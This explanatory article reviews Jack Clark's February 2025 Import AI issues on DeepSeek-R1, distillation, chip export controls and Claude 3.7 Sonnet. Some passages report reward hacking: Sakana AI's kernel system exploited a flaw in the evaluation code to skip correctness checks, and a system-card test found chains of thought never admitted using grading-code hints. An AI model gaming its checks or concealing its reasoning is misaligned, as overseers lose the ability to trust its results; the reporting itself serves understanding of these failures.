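# Import AI in February 2025: DeepSeek, chip export controls and the Paris AI Action Summit

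## What is Import AI, and what did its February 2025 issues contain?

*Import AI* is a weekly newsletter about artificial intelligence (AI) research. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has written it since 2016. Clark says he writes it to make a fast-moving technical field understandable to many people, because he believes that closing this information gap will help keep societies stable. More than 100,000 people read it every week, according to *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, a profile on the website of AI for Good, a United Nations programme.

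Import AI published four issues in February 2025, numbers 398 to 401. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a model that rivalled the best American ones, US policymakers were debating chip sales to China, and governments were about to meet in Paris to discuss AI. Clark covered DeepSeek closely in those issues but did not cover most of the politics.

### The format

An issue usually has four or five items, each about one paper, dataset or product. Clark explains what the researchers did and found, often quoting at length, and then adds his comments under the heading "Why this matters". The issue ends with "Tech Tales", a very short piece of science fiction. This layout mostly separates reporting from opinion, though his enthusiasm also shows in the summaries.

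Clark reported in *Import AI 401* on Helix, a control system for humanoid robots from the American start-up Figure. Helix combines two models that run on chips inside the robot. One model, with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), interprets camera images and spoken or written commands seven to nine times a second. The other, with 80 million parameters, turns the result into movements 200 times a second.

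In his comment, Clark said he has a toddler and spends a lot of time cleaning up and putting bananas, berries and eggs in the fridge. He now thought he would be able to buy a robot to do this by the end of 2026. In November 2024 he had considered such robots unlikely before the start of 2027, so he called the change a minor one. His evidence was a company's blog post and demonstration videos, which are a poor guide to a robot's price or reliability. The forecast is specific enough to check, since it requires a robot that does these chores and that a private buyer can order. As of 5 December 2026, less than four weeks remain.

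### Clark's position

Clark was a journalist before he worked in AI, covering neural networks for Bloomberg and distributed systems for *The Register*. He then became policy director of OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. He was the company's head of policy in February 2025, and AI for Good now lists him as Anthropic's Head of Public Benefit.

Clark's employer, Anthropic, had a stake in both DeepSeek and the chip rules. It sells access to its Claude models and keeps their parameters private, while DeepSeek was giving away a competing model. US limits on chip sales hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was defending those limits in public. In March 2025, the programmer Simon Willison linked to an interview with Clark in *Politico* (2025). He wrote that he tends to ignore grand predictions from laboratories that are raising money and trying to influence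 US policy, but that Clark's "excellent long-running newsletter" led him to take Clark more seriously than many other sources. *Import AI 397* gives some support to this view, because in it Clark (2025) offered DeepSeek "kudos" for its boldness, which is unusual for a rival's head of policy.

### Terms

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it by adjusting its parameters to improve its predictions, and the processing power this takes is called compute. A reasoning model is a language model trained further, usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. It learns to write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers.

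Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the testing and safety document for a model released in February 2025, includes an example in which a user asks for the probability of at least one six in three rolls of a die. The model first writes that the chance of no six is (5/6)³ = 125/216, then subtracts this from 1 to get 91/216, or about 42%, and only then answers the user.

Writing such steps uses compute every time someone asks a question. This is called test-time compute, to distinguish it from the compute used in training. Clark wrote in *Import AI 399* that it can dramatically improve a model's performance on a broad range of tasks.

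DeepSeek-R1 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters, run it and modify it. Its chains of thought are visible, whereas OpenAI had chosen to obscure those of its own reasoning models. This visibility matters for distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Clark explained in *Import AI 400* that a model improves more easily when it can learn from a better model's work.

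Clark calls the likely result proliferation, the spread of powerful AI to many actors beyond the few companies that first built it. Distributed training, which means training one model across several separate data centres or groups of computers, could also contribute to this spread. In *Import AI 398*, Clark pointed out that much AI policy is based on the assumption that a government can monitor a few very large computing sites. US export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China and some other countries.

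Reward hacking means scoring well on a test or goal by exploiting a flaw in how success is measured. Issue 401 describes a clear case from Sakana AI, a Japanese company that built a system to write faster kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips. Some of the kernels were bogus because the system had found a memory flaw in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check.

### The month and the four issues

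The main events ran as follows.

- **20 January 2025:** DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, which in Clark's judgement broadly matched OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tasks.
- **27 January:** Shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell about 17% in one day. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted in February that the price had mostly recovered. Clark published issue 397 on the day of the fall.
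- **29 January:** An international group of experts published the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science on AI risks. Amodei published his essay on DeepSeek and export controls the same day.
- **10 to 11 February:** Governments, companies and researchers met at the AI Action Summit in Paris.
- **24 February:** Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Clark's four issues contained nineteen items.

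| Issue | Items | Closing story |
|---|---|---|
| Issue 398, 3 February | DeepMind's low-bandwidth distributed training; open-weight models that copy themselves; Facebook's MILS, which gets language models to handle images and video without extra training; a paper on gradual human disempowerment; Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot | Spies try to stop AI from deducing classified science |
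| Issue 399, 10 February | 1.4 million reasoning examples made with DeepSeek-R1; chatbots that miss an obvious oddity in data; Apple's self-driving simulator; s1, a reasoning model trained on 1,000 examples; a $40 million call for safety research | A guide to getting rich during the singularity |
| Issue 400, 17 February | A robotics simulator; Apple's study of when distillation pays; Nvidia's use of DeepSeek-R1 to write chip code; AI-written models of human, fly and rat decisions; Microsoft's tests of a wafer-sized chip | Villagers guard a gate that lets ever stranger beings through |
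| Issue 401, 24 February | Reasoning models that cheat at chess; Sakana AI's kernels; Figure's Helix; Evo 2, a model of DNA | An encyclopedia entry from 2031 on the inner workings of AI |

Every February issue mentions DeepSeek. The company or its models appear in seven of the nineteen items, as a subject, a tool or a point of comparison. Export controls come up once, in a parenthesis in the item on Kimi k1.5. Clark wrote there that "compute still matters" and that he expected very significant models from Western laboratories with access to chips that China cannot buy. This view suits Anthropic's interests, so it needs support from people without the same stake.

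None of the four issues has an item on the Paris summit, although number 399 came out on its opening day and number 400 six days after it closed. Clark also did not cover the International AI Safety Report or the fall in Nvidia's shares, though he did call the response to DeepSeek "a bit overhyped". In January, he discussed Microsoft's plan to spend $80 billion on AI data centres in a year in *Import AI 396* (Clark, 2025), but he did not mention the coming summit there or in issue 397.

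He gave no reason for the selection. Eighteen of the February items deal with a paper, a model, a dataset or other technical work. The exception is the $40 million call for research proposals from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The issues therefore cover safety at some length, but as a research subject, and they contain almost nothing on diplomacy.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Clark also left out his own employer's new model. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) introduced what the company called the first hybrid reasoning model on the market. The model answers immediately in standard mode. In an optional extended-thinking mode, it writes a chain of thought first, and developers can cap the length of that thinking at any number of tokens up to 128,000. The price stayed at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, with thinking billed as output. Anthropic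 also released a limited preview of Claude Code, a command-line tool that edits files, runs tests and does other programming work.

The headline scores depend heavily on how much compute the model used at test time. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems, of which 489 worked on Anthropic's systems. With a simple set-up and one attempt at each problem, the model solved 63.7% of those 489, or about 62.3% of the full set if the other eleven count as failures. Anthropic also reported a score of 70.3% on the same 489 problems from a procedure that used more compute. The model made several attempts in parallel, the researchers discarded those that broke existing tests, and a scoring model ranked the rest.

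GPQA, a set of hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics, is a more extreme case. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reports a score of 84.8%, achieved with the equivalent of 256 separate samples, a scoring model and up to 64,000 thinking tokens. Customers could not reproduce this by changing a setting, because the released product had no parallel sampling.

The new Claude was relatively weak at competition mathematics. *Anthropic brings ‘extended thinking’ to Claude* (Buntz, 2025) lists its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination as 61.3%, or 80.0% with parallel sampling. DeepSeek-R1 had scored 79.8%, according to figures Clark printed in issue 398, so Claude trailed R1 unless it had a lot of extra compute. Anthropic said it had optimised somewhat less for such problems and more for the tasks businesses bring to a model.

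Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy assigns each model an AI Safety Level (ASL), and higher levels require stricter safeguards. After tests on six versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer placed the model at ASL-2, the same level as its predecessors. In trials on tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, some participants with the model got further than participants without it, but every attempt still contained critical failures. Anthropic saw a "substantial probability" that its next model might need ASL-3. In *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the thorough system card and concluded from it that things looked good for now but were "rapidly approaching the danger zone".

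One experiment in the system card is relevant to reasoning models generally. It tested whether a chain of thought is faithful, meaning that it discloses what led the model to its answer. Anthropic asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet multiple-choice questions twice, once plain and once with a clue that pointed to a particular option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours (C). When the clue moved the model to that option, Anthropic checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged the clue as the reason. On a scale where 1.0 is perfect faithfulness, the model averaged 0.30 on questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 0.19 on questions from GPQA. When the clue was grading code that gave the answer away, a stand-in for reward hacking, the score was 0.00 on both.

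The test covers only six kinds of clue and one kind of question, and Anthropic stressed that an incomplete chain of thought does not make a model deceptive. Even so, the zeros suggest that reading what a model writes before it answers may not be a reliable way to catch reward hacking.

Issue 401 came out the day Claude 3.7 Sonnet launched, so it is not surprising that it doesn't mention the model. Issue 402 doesn't mention it either. The name first appears in *Import AI 403*, where Clark quotes MIT researchers on GSM8K-Platinum, their cleaned-up version of a popular set of maths problems. On the original test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B, an older model from Meta, each made 45 errors. After the researchers removed 110 questions and corrected the answers to 10 more, Claude made 2 errors and Llama made 17. Clark was interested in the faulty test and mentioned Claude as an example.

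## Why did Clark think DeepSeek-R1 guaranteed the spread of powerful AI?

Clark made the argument in issue 397, on 27 January 2025, and his February issues build on it. DeepSeek had published R1's parameters and a paper on how to use the model's output to turn weaker models into reasoning models. Clark wrote that AI capabilities worldwide "just took a one-way ratchet forward" and concluded that no company or government could now restrict the ability to make reasoning models to a few laboratories.

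### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model with 671 billion parameters, trained to predict text on 14.8 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper, first describes an experiment called R1-Zero, in which researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model without showing it any worked solutions. The model wrote 16 answers to each of a set of problems with checkable answers, and a program rewarded correct results and use of the required layout.

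The training method compares each answer with the others in its group of 16. An answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn one point, while the other 12 earn nothing, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. A correct answer then has an advantage of about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. During this training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also began to write longer chains of thought and to go back over its own work.

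R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1 itself, DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained it in four stages:

1. Researchers fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on a few thousand chains of thought. R1-Zero had written the originals, and human annotators and DeepSeek-V3 made them readable.
2. They applied reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
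3. The resulting model answered a large set of questions several times each, and the researchers kept only correct answers. This gave about 600,000 reasoning examples. They added about 200,000 on writing, factual questions and other tasks, and fine-tuned the base model on the whole set.
4. A second round of reinforcement learning rewarded helpful and harmless answers as well as correct ones.

DeepSeek then fine-tuned six smaller models on the same 800,000 examples. The models came from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families and had 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to any of them, yet the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that does not reason before answering, scored 9.3%.

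Clark called this the most underhyped part of the release. His heading mistakenly gave the amount of data as 800,000 tokens instead of 800,000 samples. The samples average about 5,400 tokens each, or 4.3 billion in all, which is still only about 0.03% of what the base model was trained on.

DeepSeek later put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, including R1-Zero. That covers 147,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, but not the training of the base model, V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives $5.576 million for V3 at the same rent, so the reasoning stage made up about 5% of the combined cost. Neither figure includes salaries or earlier experiments.

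### What Clark concluded about control

Clark argued that the DeepSeek paper showed that restricting compute and electricity was not enough to limit the spread of reasoning models. If fewer than a million examples can turn an ordinary model into a reasoning model, then anyone trying to limit the spread must also guard the websites and services through which people use reasoning models, because chains of thought can leak out there and be copied. OpenAI had made this copying harder by hiding its models' chains of thought.

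R1 removed that obstacle. Anyone could collect its chains of thought and fine-tune another model on them, and DeepSeek could not recall the copies people had already downloaded. The paper also explained the reinforcement learning, so others could produce their own examples. Clark wrote that all these forms of control "have become moot".

### Reasoning models from very little data

Three weeks after R1's release, Clark reported in issue 399 that others were already doing this. Prime Intellect, a start-up that works on distributed training, had used R1 to produce SYNTHETIC-1, a free dataset of 1.4 million reasoning examples. It contains 777,000 mathematics problems, 313,000 open-ended science questions and about 275,000 coding tasks. Programs checked the answers where they could, for instance by running tests on code, and language models judged the open-ended ones. Clark thought Prime Intellect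 had proved his point. The company had shown that outsiders could produce such data quickly and in bulk, but a dataset alone does not show how good the resulting models will be.

The same issue covered an actual model, *s1*. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to make a model that reasons well and improves with more test-time compute. They collected 59,029 questions, including problems from Stanford's doctoral exams in probability and brain-teasers from job interviews at trading firms. A Google Gemini model wrote a chain of thought and an answer for each question.

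The researchers then removed faulty entries and every question that either of two Qwen models could already solve, which left 24,496. From these they drew 1,000 questions across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long chains of thought. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this set took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours.

Only 53.6% of the answers in the final set were correct, according to the team's automatic grader. The researchers accepted this because they wanted the model to learn how to reason more than they wanted it to learn the right answers. Their selection of questions seems to have mattered more than the answers' correctness. A model trained on 1,000 questions picked at random scored 36.7% on AIME 2024, against 50.0% for the selected set. Training on all 59,000 questions took 394 chip-hours and gave 53.3%, which is one more problem solved than with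 the selected set, since AIME has only 30 problems.

The team controlled test-time compute with a method they called budget forcing. A reasoning model writes a special marker when it has finished thinking. To shorten the thinking, the software inserts this marker early, and the model has to answer. To lengthen it, the software blocks the marker and adds the word "Wait", and the model continues. In one example, s1 counted two r's in "raspberry" and tried to stop. After the added "Wait", it reread the question, counted again and found three.

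Budget forcing raised s1's AIME score from 50.0% (15 problems) to 56.7% (17 problems). The gains levelled off when the researchers blocked the marker up to six times, and blocking it too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

Muennighoff and colleagues compared s1 with its base model and with larger efforts. MATH-500 contains 500 competition problems, and the GPQA column uses the test's hardest subset.

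| Model | Examples used to teach reasoning | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (s1's base) | None reported | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1, with budget forcing | 1,000 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| Qwen 32B distilled from R1 | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Well over 800,000 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| OpenAI o1 | Not disclosed | 74.4% | 94.8% | 77.3% |

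Clark wrote that s1 does not approach R1 or o1. That is right for AIME and GPQA, but s1 came within two points of o1 on MATH-500. He left open how much the quality of the chains of thought matters. The s1 team partly answered this a week after releasing the model, when they replaced Gemini's chains with R1's for the same 1,000 questions. Without budget forcing, the new model, s1.1, scored 50.0% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 26.7% for s1. DeepSeek's own distilled Qwen model of the same size scored 49.6% after training on 800 times as many examples.

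The team also tried Claude 3.7, which Clark's employer sells, as the teacher. In this test, it produced worse results than R1, a free Chinese model.

### Kimi k1.5

Other companies could also build reasoning models without copying R1. In issue 398, Clark described one such model, Kimi k1.5, from the start-up Moonshot. Moonshot put more emphasis on collecting good training data than DeepSeek had, fine-tuned its model on long chains of thought and then applied reinforcement learning. Kimi scored 77.5% on AIME 2024, against 79.8% for R1 and 79.2% for a later version of o1 than the one in the table. On MMLU, Kimi scored 87.4, R1 90.8 and o1 91.8.

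On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, Clark's figures were 62.5 for Kimi, 65.9 for R1 and 67.2 for o1. *DeepSeek-R1* gives o1 only 63.4 on that test, so it is not clear whether R1 or o1 was ahead. Clark guessed that Kimi was marginally weaker than R1 but said he would need to use it to be sure. Moonshot kept Kimi's parameters private, so others could not download the model, but it did show that DeepSeek was not the only Chinese team able to do this work.

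### When distillation pays

Issue 400 covered *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), a more general study of distillation, mostly by researchers at Apple. The researchers trained "teacher" and "student" models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. DeepSeek's small models learned from finished text, whereas Apple's student models learned to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. The study compared distillation with ordinary pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text without a teacher, although Clark's heading presents the choice as between distilling and fine-tuning.

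The researchers measured performance by cross-entropy, a score for how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. In simplified form, their formula for the student's score is:

L_S = L_T + G × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

Here L_S is the student's cross-entropy and L_T is the teacher's. N is the number of parameters in the student, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A, B, α, β and γ are positive constants fitted to the experiments. The bracketed term shrinks as the student gets bigger or trains on more tokens, which brings L_S closer to L_T.

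G grows as the teacher gets stronger relative to the student. A better teacher lowers L_T but raises G, because the student finds it harder to imitate. Beyond a certain point, the rise in G outweighs the fall in L_T and the student gets worse, which researchers call the capacity gap. Clark compared this to a five-year-old who can learn something from a high-school maths teacher but would only be confused by a postgraduate tutor.

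Distillation beats ordinary training if two conditions hold. The student's training budget must stay below a limit that rises with the student's size, since ordinary training catches up once it has enough data and compute. The teacher must also already exist or have other uses, because training the student directly works better than training a teacher just to produce one student.

That second condition matters most for Clark's argument, because DeepSeek had given everyone a strong teacher for free. Clark wrote that "the science of proliferation is coming together before our eyes". The study supports him on the economics, but it is weaker evidence of how well a particular student of R1 will reason, because it measured text prediction and its largest model had less than 2% of R1's parameters.

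### What the cheap models depended on

The seven chip-hours for s1 covered only the last step of training. Google had already trained the teacher, and Alibaba had trained the base model, Qwen. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that Qwen learned to reason from the trillions of tokens in its pretraining and that their fine-tuning "just activates it". *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) states more firmly that reasoning ability is "latent in pretrained weights", but it relies on the same experiment. If this explanation is right, the base model is still the expensive part of a reasoning model.

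DeepSeek's failures support the same conclusion. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that early attempts at reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on AIME. A later attempt worked on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics, which scored 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. A base model's earlier training seems to matter as well as its size.

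DeepSeek also tested whether a smaller model could do as well without learning from a larger one. It gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and the model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. The version distilled from R1 scored 72.6%. At this size, distillation took less computing power and produced a better model, which supports Clark's argument. But DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the best existing abilities may require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Distillation helps other developers catch up with the leading models, but these experiments give no reason to think it helps them build better ones.

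R1, which is now available to everyone, may also have had help of this kind. Clark wrote that DeepSeek "is widely thought" to have trained partly on chains of thought from OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek says it trained the base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. It denies deliberately adding OpenAI's output in the last phase of pretraining.

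Clark was justified in saying "guaranteed" about reasoning at roughly R1's level, because people who already have a good open-weight base model can add that ability cheaply and nobody can take it away. His claim that controls had become moot goes too far. Better reasoning models will need better base models, which only organisations with a lot of compute can train, and those organisations can stop releasing the weights.

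### Did R1 speed up AI research?

Clark thought open release would also make AI develop faster. He described SYNTHETIC-1 as "recursive development", because one model was writing data to train the next. In issue 400 he reported that Nvidia had used R1 to write kernels. R1 wrote code, a second program checked it and suggested a new prompt, and the cycle repeated. After 15 minutes this produced an improved kernel for attention, the operation a language model uses to relate the tokens in a text to one another. Giving R1 more time to think led to better kernels.

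Clark titled the item "AI bootstrapping is definitely here". Nvidia's result is useful automation, but people chose the task and built the checker. A faster kernel makes a model cheaper to train or run, which is still far from a model designing its successor, as Clark acknowledged.

Sakana AI went further with its "AI CUDA Engineer", which Clark covered in issue 401. CUDA is Nvidia's system for programming its chips. Sakana's software translated standard AI code into CUDA, produced many variants of each kernel, kept the better ones and combined their features. The company reported kernels 10 to 100 times faster than the usual versions. Some of its kernels came from reward hacking, so the reported speeds are not reliable evidence of progress.

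DeepSeek had run into the same problem while training R1. When it used another model to judge how helpful the answers were, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. This is one reason it preferred to score answers with fixed rules wherever they could be marked right or wrong. Automated improvement of this kind depends on a reliable check of the results, and Sakana's check was flawed.

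Clark still predicted that by the end of 2025 there would be "at least one widely used CUDA kernel in the wild" built through AI-driven optimisation. Neither project he cited shows whether he was right, since Nvidia's was an experiment and Sakana's needed repair before anyone could rely on it. The forecast is also harder to score than his prediction about household robots, because he did not say how many users a kernel would need, or whether one that a single company runs across all its data centres would count as widely used.

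### How far reasoning models spread

Clark expected people to train tens of thousands of interesting reasoning models in 2025. Later work supports his expectation that such models would multiply, but does not count them. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a review of the field, describes versions of s1.1 in several sizes and EXAONE-4.0, a model from the South Korean company LG with an ordinary mode and a reasoning mode. The smaller of the two EXAONE-4.0 versions has only 1.2 billion parameters.

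Adding reasoning also stayed cheap compared with building a base model. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists the cost of reinforcement learning for the Chinese company MiniMax's MiniMax-M1 as $530,000. That paid for three weeks on 512 H800 chips, or about 258,000 chip-hours. The figure excludes MiniMax's earlier training of an existing model on another 7.5 trillion tokens. Training Apertus-70B from scratch took about six million chip-hours on newer H200 chips.

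Open-weight models came very close to the best closed ones in January 2025. Four days after its release, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Gemini model in one ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous answers. The closed models' lead soon widened again. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest setting, scored 80.9% on the 2025 AIME, against 70.0% for R1, and 79.7% on GPQA, against 71.5%. In December 2026 the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. A government may therefore have only those months to prepare for a dangerous new ability before anyone can download a model that has it.

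## Did DeepSeek show that chip export controls had failed?

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 to keep Chinese companies from getting the compute they need for the strongest models. DeepSeek's R1 came out just over two years later and nearly matched the best American models. This is weaker evidence that the restrictions had failed than it appears, because DeepSeek could buy many of its chips legally.

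### Which chips did DeepSeek have?

Chinese companies could never legally buy Nvidia's H100. They could buy the H800, a version with slower connections between chips, until the US banned it in October 2023. In January 2025 they could still buy the H20, which is less efficient for training but more efficient for running a finished model.

DeepSeek reported training V3 and R1 on H800s. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated the company's total stock at about 50,000 chips, a mix of all three types. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei warned that this report might be wrong. He valued the chips at about $1 billion and guessed that the major American AI companies had no more than two to three times as many. If DeepSeek had H100s, someone must have smuggled them, although Nvidia said the company's advances complied fully with the controls. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, also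 had 10,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, according to a 2024 article by the journalist Lily Yu.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a much broader rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and controlled exports of some model weights (trained parameters). The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the current rules by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

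### The case against the controls

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at less than $6 million. Some critics argued that if a modest number of weakened chips could produce a model that good, keeping the best chips out of China would achieve little. Others thought the controls had backfired, because scarcity had forced Chinese engineers to become more efficient and given customers in China a reason to buy from Nvidia's Chinese rivals. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said they had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own chips.

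Huang wanted to keep a large market, but on an earnings call that February he dismissed the idea that DeepSeek would reduce demand for compute (Fortune, 2025). If he was right, the first argument is doubtful, because a country that cannot buy chips loses more when each chip becomes more useful.

Amodei replied that the controls were never meant to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China. He also denied that scarcity was the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations, since reported figures showed it was not much shorter of chips than its American competitors. R1 is a poor test of the controls because DeepSeek had a large stock of chips and built the model when adding reasoning was still cheap. Nobody knows what the company would have built with more chips.

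The objection that export controls speed up China's own chip-making is harder to dismiss. Shakeel Hashim, who supports the controls, accepts this in Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, but he argues that China will still need years to catch up and that those years may matter most.

### Why Clark and Amodei thought chips still mattered

Clark's only comment on the subject in February was a parenthetical remark in the item on Kimi k1.5. He called the reaction to DeepSeek overhyped because "compute still matters", and he expected Western laboratories to prove this with models trained on chips that China could not buy. He also expected competition to be much closer "for a while" because reasoning models were still new. He took the controls as given and did not say whether they were good policy.

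Amodei had published the full argument five days earlier. It starts from two trends. Models improve steadily as developers spend more on training, and the cost of reaching any given level keeps falling, by his guess about fourfold a year. He used these trends to estimate what V3 should have cost, starting from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained nine to twelve months earlier for "a few $10M's". Normal progress would make an equally good model three to four times cheaper by the time of V3. Amodei thought V3 was also worse than Sonnet, by enough to halve the expected cost, so it should have cost about an eighth as much.

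If Sonnet cost $30 million, a model like V3 should have cost $3.75 million, and DeepSeek's reported $5.6 million was above the trend. If Sonnet cost $45 million, DeepSeek's figure was on the trend. Amodei praised the engineering behind V3 but concluded that its cost was in line with the expected decline in costs. Outsiders cannot check this, because he did not give Sonnet's exact cost and both factors are his own estimates.

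Amodei explained R1 separately. He said companies had only just begun using reinforcement learning to teach models to reason, and spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, so any company with a strong base model could catch up for the moment. He expected this to end quickly, as the leaders raised their spending on this stage to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions.

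He also did not think that cheaper training would reduce the demand for chips, because better models are worth so much that companies spend the savings on them. He predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. American companies would have those chips, but China would have to import them, because Huawei's chips were less capable and Huawei might not be able to make enough. Smugglers might hide $1 billion worth of chips, but hiding $10 billion or $100 billion worth would be much harder.

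Amodei concluded that "well-enforced" controls would decide whether China had very powerful AI at the same time as the United States. He feared that if the two countries were level, China might put more of its talent and money into military uses and take the lead. This argument depends heavily on timing. If very powerful AI takes another fifteen years, China may have its own supply of good chips by then, and the controls will have helped to create it.

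Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so both men had a stake in this argument. Amodei defended the existing controls and also called for a ban on the H20. He wrote that he did not see DeepSeek's researchers as adversaries and that his concern was the Chinese government.

### Building models and copying them

Clark had declared controls on reasoning models moot a week before he wrote that compute still matters. The two statements are consistent if they concern different activities. A company needs many chips to build a new frontier model, and export controls can make those chips scarce. It needs far fewer to download R1 or distil another model from it, so chip controls do little to stop the spread of existing abilities.

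Copying also shortens the lead that the controls are supposed to protect. If Chinese companies can distil each new American model within months, an advantage in chips may keep American companies ahead for only that long. Amodei avoided this issue by taking no position on whether DeepSeek had distilled Western models.

The issue became urgent in July 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 alarmed Washington. Senior US officials accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of distilling American models. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, also said that Moonshot had almost certainly trained K3 on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are newer than the ones DeepSeek used, either smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand. Transformer notes that nobody knows how much of K3's ability came from distillation and how much from Moonshot's own ingenuity. If Kratsios is right about the chips,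 K3 shows that the controls were poorly enforced, but not that China can do without American hardware.

A company that copies a model still needs chips to run it. Moonshot had to stop accepting new K3 subscribers because demand was nearing the limit of its computing capacity.

### Training across several data centres

Clark saw another problem for governments in Streaming DiLoCo, a training method from Google DeepMind that he covered in issue 398. In ordinary training, chips exchange updates after every step. This needs very fast connections, so developers usually put the chips in one place. With DiLoCo, an earlier DeepMind method, separate groups of chips each train a copy of the model for many steps before they combine their changes. Streaming DiLoCo reduces the traffic further:

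- The groups synchronise one part of the model at a time, which lowers the peak load on the network.
- They continue training while the updates travel, so the chips do not sit idle.
- They send the updates as 4-bit numbers, although they still calculate in 32 bits. For a model with 4 billion parameters, this shrinks a full update from 16 gigabytes to 2.

The method needs about 100 times less bandwidth and produces models of roughly the same quality. The researchers tested it by training models with 35 million to 4 billion parameters, but only simulated the training of models with 10 billion and 100 billion parameters.

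Clark imagined a thousand AI models, each trained on a thousand or more distant computers that exchange information "below the waterline" of official monitoring. He thought this would happen by default. A regulator watching for very large data centres would miss such a training run because no single site would stand out.

The largest example he gave was INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters that Prime Intellect had trained with an open-source version of the original DiLoCo. DeepSeek-V3 took roughly 55 times as much computation to train, judging by the number of tokens and the parameters each model uses per token. In May 2025 Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, which has 32 billion parameters, but the company started from a finished Alibaba model and used its distributed network only for further reinforcement learning. Neither project comes close to training a frontier model from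 scratch on a distributed network.

Distributed training also weakens some policies more than others. It reduces the bandwidth a training run needs but not the computation, so a developer who splits a run between ten sites still needs about as many chips. A government that limits the number of chips a country can buy therefore keeps most of its leverage. The method would be most useful to someone who had smuggled or rented chips in small batches and wanted to combine them.

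### How the rules have changed

Amodei wanted tighter controls. American policy has since moved in both directions:

- **April to July 2025:** The Trump administration halted sales of the H20 to China and reversed the decision three months later, as Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, describes.
- **January 2026:** The administration began to consider applications to sell China the H200, a more powerful chip, case by case.
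- **31 May 2026:** The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, confirmed that sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), Trump officials disputed whether there had ever been a loophole.
- **19 November 2026:** A new rule on remote access to chips took effect.

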